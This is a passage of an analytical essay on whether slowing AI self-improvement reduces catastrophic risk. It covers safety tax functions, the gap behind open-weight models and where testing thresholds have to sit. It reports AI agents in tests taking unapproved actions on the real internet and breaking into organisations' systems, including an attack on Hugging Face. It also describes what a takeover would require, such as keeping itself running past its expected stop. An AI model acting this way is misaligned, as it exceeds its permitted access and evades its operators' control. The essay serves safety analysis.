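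AISI, a government testing body, ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks, and some took actions on the real internet that it had not approved. According to OpenAI, AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the hacking safeguards on OpenAI's model. AISI had told the agents which systems were off limits but not how they were allowed to use the internet. OpenAI's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took two unapproved actions while looking for a way into the simulated network.

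Most of these incidents happened because a model pursued its task by means nobody had approved, often in a test with a design mistake. Clearer instructions and better-isolated computers would probably have prevented some of them. But developers will keep making such mistakes, so a model that is safe only when every test is set up correctly will sometimes cause harm.

### From intrusion to catastrophe

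The reported damage consists of stolen code, exposed credentials, unauthorised access and cleanup costs, all far below Sotala's threshold for a catastrophe, which is ten million deaths. No test has shown an AI carrying a plan through to mass harm, and no responsible tester would allow an AI to attempt it.

The test results overstate what most people could do with a public model, because AISI's simulated networks had weak defences and testers often turned off safeguards that would have blocked an ordinary user. They are a better guide to what a developer's own agents, or someone who had stolen the model, could do. The tests could also understate the danger, because AISI gave models only ten attempts at each network and the biology trial used models that are now well over a year old.

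The attack on Hugging Face also lacked some of what a takeover would need. The agents were trying to pass a test, and most of them stopped when their runs ended. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many runs finished at once, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified. METR doesn't know why they finished together. An AI trying to take power would have to keep itself running after its developer expected it to stop, and continue after its victims noticed it.

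It is tempting to take comfort from the fact that no catastrophe has happened, but this is very weak evidence. The rule of three applies to time as well as to tests. If catastrophes happen at random at a constant average rate, T years without one show with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below:

3/T per year

One year without a catastrophe, with models as capable as those of 2026, therefore rules out only rates above three catastrophes a year. Ruling out a rate above one a century would take 300 such years, but developers replace their best models every few months. We can learn more from intrusions because they are more common. Several companies' models broke into real systems within a few months in 2026, so the rate at which AI agents do this, at least under test conditions, is clearly not close to zero.

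## Would slower self-improvement make the dangerous stage safer or only longer?

By the end of 2026, AI agents had broken into real organisations' computers. If testing slows self-improvement from here, the world will spend longer with models that are about this capable or somewhat more so. People could use the extra months to repair software and learn how agents misbehave, but criminals could also use them to plan attacks, and more developers could build dangerous models of their own. Delaying superintelligence may therefore also prolong the stage in which a moderately superhuman AI could cause a catastrophe.

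### What people can do with more time

People don't think faster when technology advances faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, imagines the last hundred years of technological and political change happening in ten. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis, which brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war in 1962, would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the American side had had only 24 hours to decide, it would probably have chosen a very different and much riskier course. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the tenfold speedup to a century of normal progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They don't argue that slower progress would be better overall, since faster research could also bring medical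 advances and wealth.

The same applies to defences that depend on people. If hospitals take six months to install a software patch and AI capability doubles every two months, attackers' models become eight times as capable in the meantime. If capability doubles every six months, those models become only twice as capable.

Slower progress may also come in smaller steps. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could make the jumps between models much larger, so that society loses the chance to learn from the harm that less powerful AIs do. The attack on Hugging Face did limited damage, and OpenAI tightened its security afterwards. If the first agents to escape had been far more capable, they might have caused a disaster before OpenAI learned to do so.

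But a slowdown doesn't guarantee smaller steps. A developer could spend two years building one enormous model and test it only at the end, with no intermediate models to learn from.

### Counting the months at risk

An invented example shows what a longer dangerous stage might cost. Suppose each month of the stage brings a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in t months is:

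1 − 0.995ᵗ

This comes to about 3.0 per cent if the stage lasts six months and 11.3 per cent if it lasts 24.

Now suppose people use the time to build defences, and the monthly risk falls smoothly by half every six months. Adding up the risk over t months gives about:

0.5% × 8.66 × (1 − ½^(t/6))

The 8.66 is 6/ln 2, which comes from adding up a quantity that halves every six months. The formula gives 2.2 per cent for six months and 4.1 per cent for 24 months. The exact figures are 2.1 and 4.0 per cent, slightly lower because a later month adds to the total only if no catastrophe has already happened. Even if the stage never ended, the total would stay below 4.3 per cent.

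The monthly risk could also rise, for instance because more people get hold of dangerous models. The last row of the table supposes that it doubles every year:

| Monthly risk | Six-month stage | 24-month stage | Extra risk from the longer stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5% | 3.0% | 11.3% | About 8 points |
| Halves every six months | 2.1% | 4.0% | About 2 points |
| Doubles every year | 3.5% | 22.9% | About 19 points |

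The longer stage is riskier in every row, so slowing down reduces the total risk only if it makes the next stage, with more capable AI, safer by more than the risk it adds. Suppose the next stage would carry a 20 per cent risk if the world reached it after six months. If the monthly risk stays the same, the extra 18 months must reduce the next stage's risk to below about 12 per cent. If defences halve the monthly risk every six months, reducing it to below 18.5 per cent is enough. If the monthly risk doubles every year, even eliminating the next stage's risk would only roughly offset the risk added by the delay.

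The answer therefore depends mainly on whether the monthly risk falls during the dangerous stage, and how fast. Nobody has measured this for AI. It depends on what people do with the time, not just on the technology.

Some risks also depend on the number of new models rather than the number of months. For example, a new model might escape the first time staff give it tools. If six new models each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this way, the total risk is 5.9 per cent, whether they arrive over six months or 24. If careful testing halves the chance for each model, the total falls to 3.0 per cent. A slowdown caused by good testing therefore helps more against accidents with new models than against misuse of existing ones.

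### Where the safety tax peaks

The risk also depends on how much developers invest in safety, and the amount they need may change as AI becomes more capable. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) describes this for dangerous technologies in general. Builders who know how to use fire-resistant materials can keep using them, even in much larger buildings, at little extra cost. In computer security, new systems keep giving attackers new ways in, so the work never ends. Many problems share features of both. Error-correcting codes, for instance, solve the problem of noisy signals but make every transmission slightly less efficient.

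Cotton-Barratt measures the safety tax as the ratio of total investment in safety to total investment in capability. A safety tax function gives the ratio needed at each level of capability. Here is an invented one:

| Total spent on capability | Total safety spending needed | Safety tax |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | 1% |
| $10 billion | $5 billion | 50% |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | 10% |
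| $1 trillion | $20 billion | 2% |

A developer that always spends 10 per cent as much on safety as on capability spends enough in three of the four rows. But when it has spent $10 billion on capability, it has spent only $1 billion of the $5 billion it needs to spend on safety. To stay safe, it has to spend the other $4 billion before it spends any more on capability.

Cotton-Barratt expects most dangerous technologies to have a peak like this. A weak technology needs little safety work, and a mature one needs only the ongoing work of applying known methods. In between, developers also have to do the research that finds those methods. There could be several peaks, or the effort might never rise above its final level if people finish the safety research early. For AI, he thinks the peak probably comes when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. One reason to agree is that AI may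 speed up capability research before safety research, because capability is easier to score.

He guesses that whether developers can coordinate to stay safe depends most on how high the safety tax peaks. If it never rises above 0.1 per cent, coordination should be fairly easy. If they ever have to invest 1,000 times as much in safety as in capability, it will take very serious coordination. A sudden peak is harder to handle than a gradual one, and just after a large jump in capability, nearly all new work may have to go into safety for a while. People may also be more willing to accept a high tax briefly than for years. The long-run level matters because, over time, developers who put more into safety than their rivals can lose out to them.

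The curves are a way of thinking about the problem and are not based on data. Cotton-Barratt also draws a separate curve for each level of risk that people might accept. He expects these curves to lie close together when engineers understand a problem well, so that a little more spending makes the technology much safer. For AI they may be far apart, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. A developer could then spend heavily on safety and still not know whether it had spent enough.

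The verification burden is part of the safety tax, but it won't necessarily slow developers down when that tax is highest. If testing takes longest near superintelligence, most of the delay will come too late. A delay before the dangerous stage would add the least risk, because people could repair software and stockpile medicines while the monthly risk was still low. But it couldn't replace all the time needed later. Cotton-Barratt points out that some safety work may be possible only once AI has reached a certain level.

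A high tax also puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals don't pay it. Gooen's *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* (2026) argues that developers could reserve expensive, very safe agents for the tasks that carry catastrophic risk, which are less than 1 per cent of the total. Suppose a safe agent costs 20 times as much as an ordinary one, and all tasks are otherwise equally expensive. Using the safe agent for everything would multiply a company's costs by 20, but using it for 1 per cent of tasks would raise them by only 19 per cent. However, it is difficult to recognise the dangerous tasks in advance. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI wrongly believed that the model in one of its training runs couldn't reach the live internet.

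### How quickly others catch up

If only the leading developers bear the verification burden, others will gain on them. The followers that matter most for misuse are those that release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates of how far these models trail the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) look at hacking ability:

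| Source | Ability | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The rows don't show a clear trend, because the tests differ. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the general gap as slightly wider than in October 2025, while AISI found that the hacking gap had narrowed. The true gaps may also be larger, since *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate them by almost a factor of two. A measured gap of four months would then be nearly eight.

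AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, it did about as well as a closed model from almost seven months earlier, and cost an estimated $46 per attempt compared with about $85 for the closed model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agrees that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

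Suppose the best open-weight model is six months behind the leaders. If testing halves the leaders' pace and the followers keep theirs, the followers gain half a month every month and catch up after a year. The most capable model would then belong to a developer that tests less, and its weights would be public. AISI points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model, and users can often easily undo its training to refuse dangerous requests.

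Slowing the leaders may shrink their lead less than it seems, because followers that learn from the leaders' models and published ideas would slow down too. OpenAI's roughly 25 days of training pauses in 2026 were only an eighth to a fifth of a lead of four to seven months, but longer delays would matter. A joint slowdown of the kind Amodei called for would preserve the lead only if the followers joined it.

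Existing rules don't require them to. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the White House's voluntary reviews for hacking risk covered certain closed models but apparently no open ones. Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. A critic quoted in the article responds that attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital needs longer to adapt.

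The gap gives defenders a head start while it lasts. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that defenders with early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after Anthropic announced that model, Fasano and colleagues judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was similarly capable of building complete attacks. They work with Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the five-month gap they report is close to Barry's figure for the same model.

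Attackers can also learn from security fixes. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes before sending them to users, so an attacker could use them to help find flaws that were still in users' browsers.

Testing can even shorten defenders' head start. If a two-month test delays their access to a closed model, and the open-weight model still arrives on the same date, a five-month head start shrinks to three months. A developer can avoid this by letting trusted defenders use the model while testing continues.

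### Where the tests have to start

For testing to help, developers or governments have to set thresholds below the level of capability where the danger begins, and require tests before the use that creates it:

| Danger | When the tests have to be complete |
|---|---|
| People use the model to make weapons or break into computers | Before customers can use it, and before anyone publishes its weights |
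| The model acts against its operators | Before staff give it tools or network access, even for training or tests |
| The model passes bad goals on to its successors | Before it helps to build the next model |

A test before public release covers only the first row. Ord warns that a single AI with bad goals could deliberately corrupt all later ones. That risk belongs to the last row, where a release test may come several generations too late. Testers face a difficulty in the second row, because a test of hacking ability has to give the model some tools. They can start in a sealed environment with harmless targets and add access only as the model passes.

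OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI had rated any model Critical, the only level at which its framework requires safeguards during development. A threshold meant to prevent such attacks therefore has to be lower. No threshold for a single model would prevent the slow loss of control that Christiano describes, because it comes from many organisations each handing a little more work to AI.

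The threshold also has to leave a margin for errors and for the time it takes to prepare. Suppose that danger begins at a score of 200 on some test, the test can be wrong by 3 points, models gain 2 points a month, and safeguards take four months to build. The developer has to start building them at:

200 − 3 − (2 × 4) = 189

If AI research doubles its pace to 4 points a month, the threshold has to fall to 181. A developer that sets its threshold once and then speeds up its research can lose the margin without noticing.

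Large jumps can make even a well-placed threshold useless. If each new model scores 15 points more than the last, a model scoring 188 falls just short of the threshold of 189, and its successor scores 203, already past the danger point. The developer would have to test the successor repeatedly during training, or take smaller steps. Ord mentions limits on how much capability may rise each month and compulsory pauses at set levels. He also suggests requiring the leading companies to report the time between one model and the next, which would warn regulators when it was getting too short for the tests.
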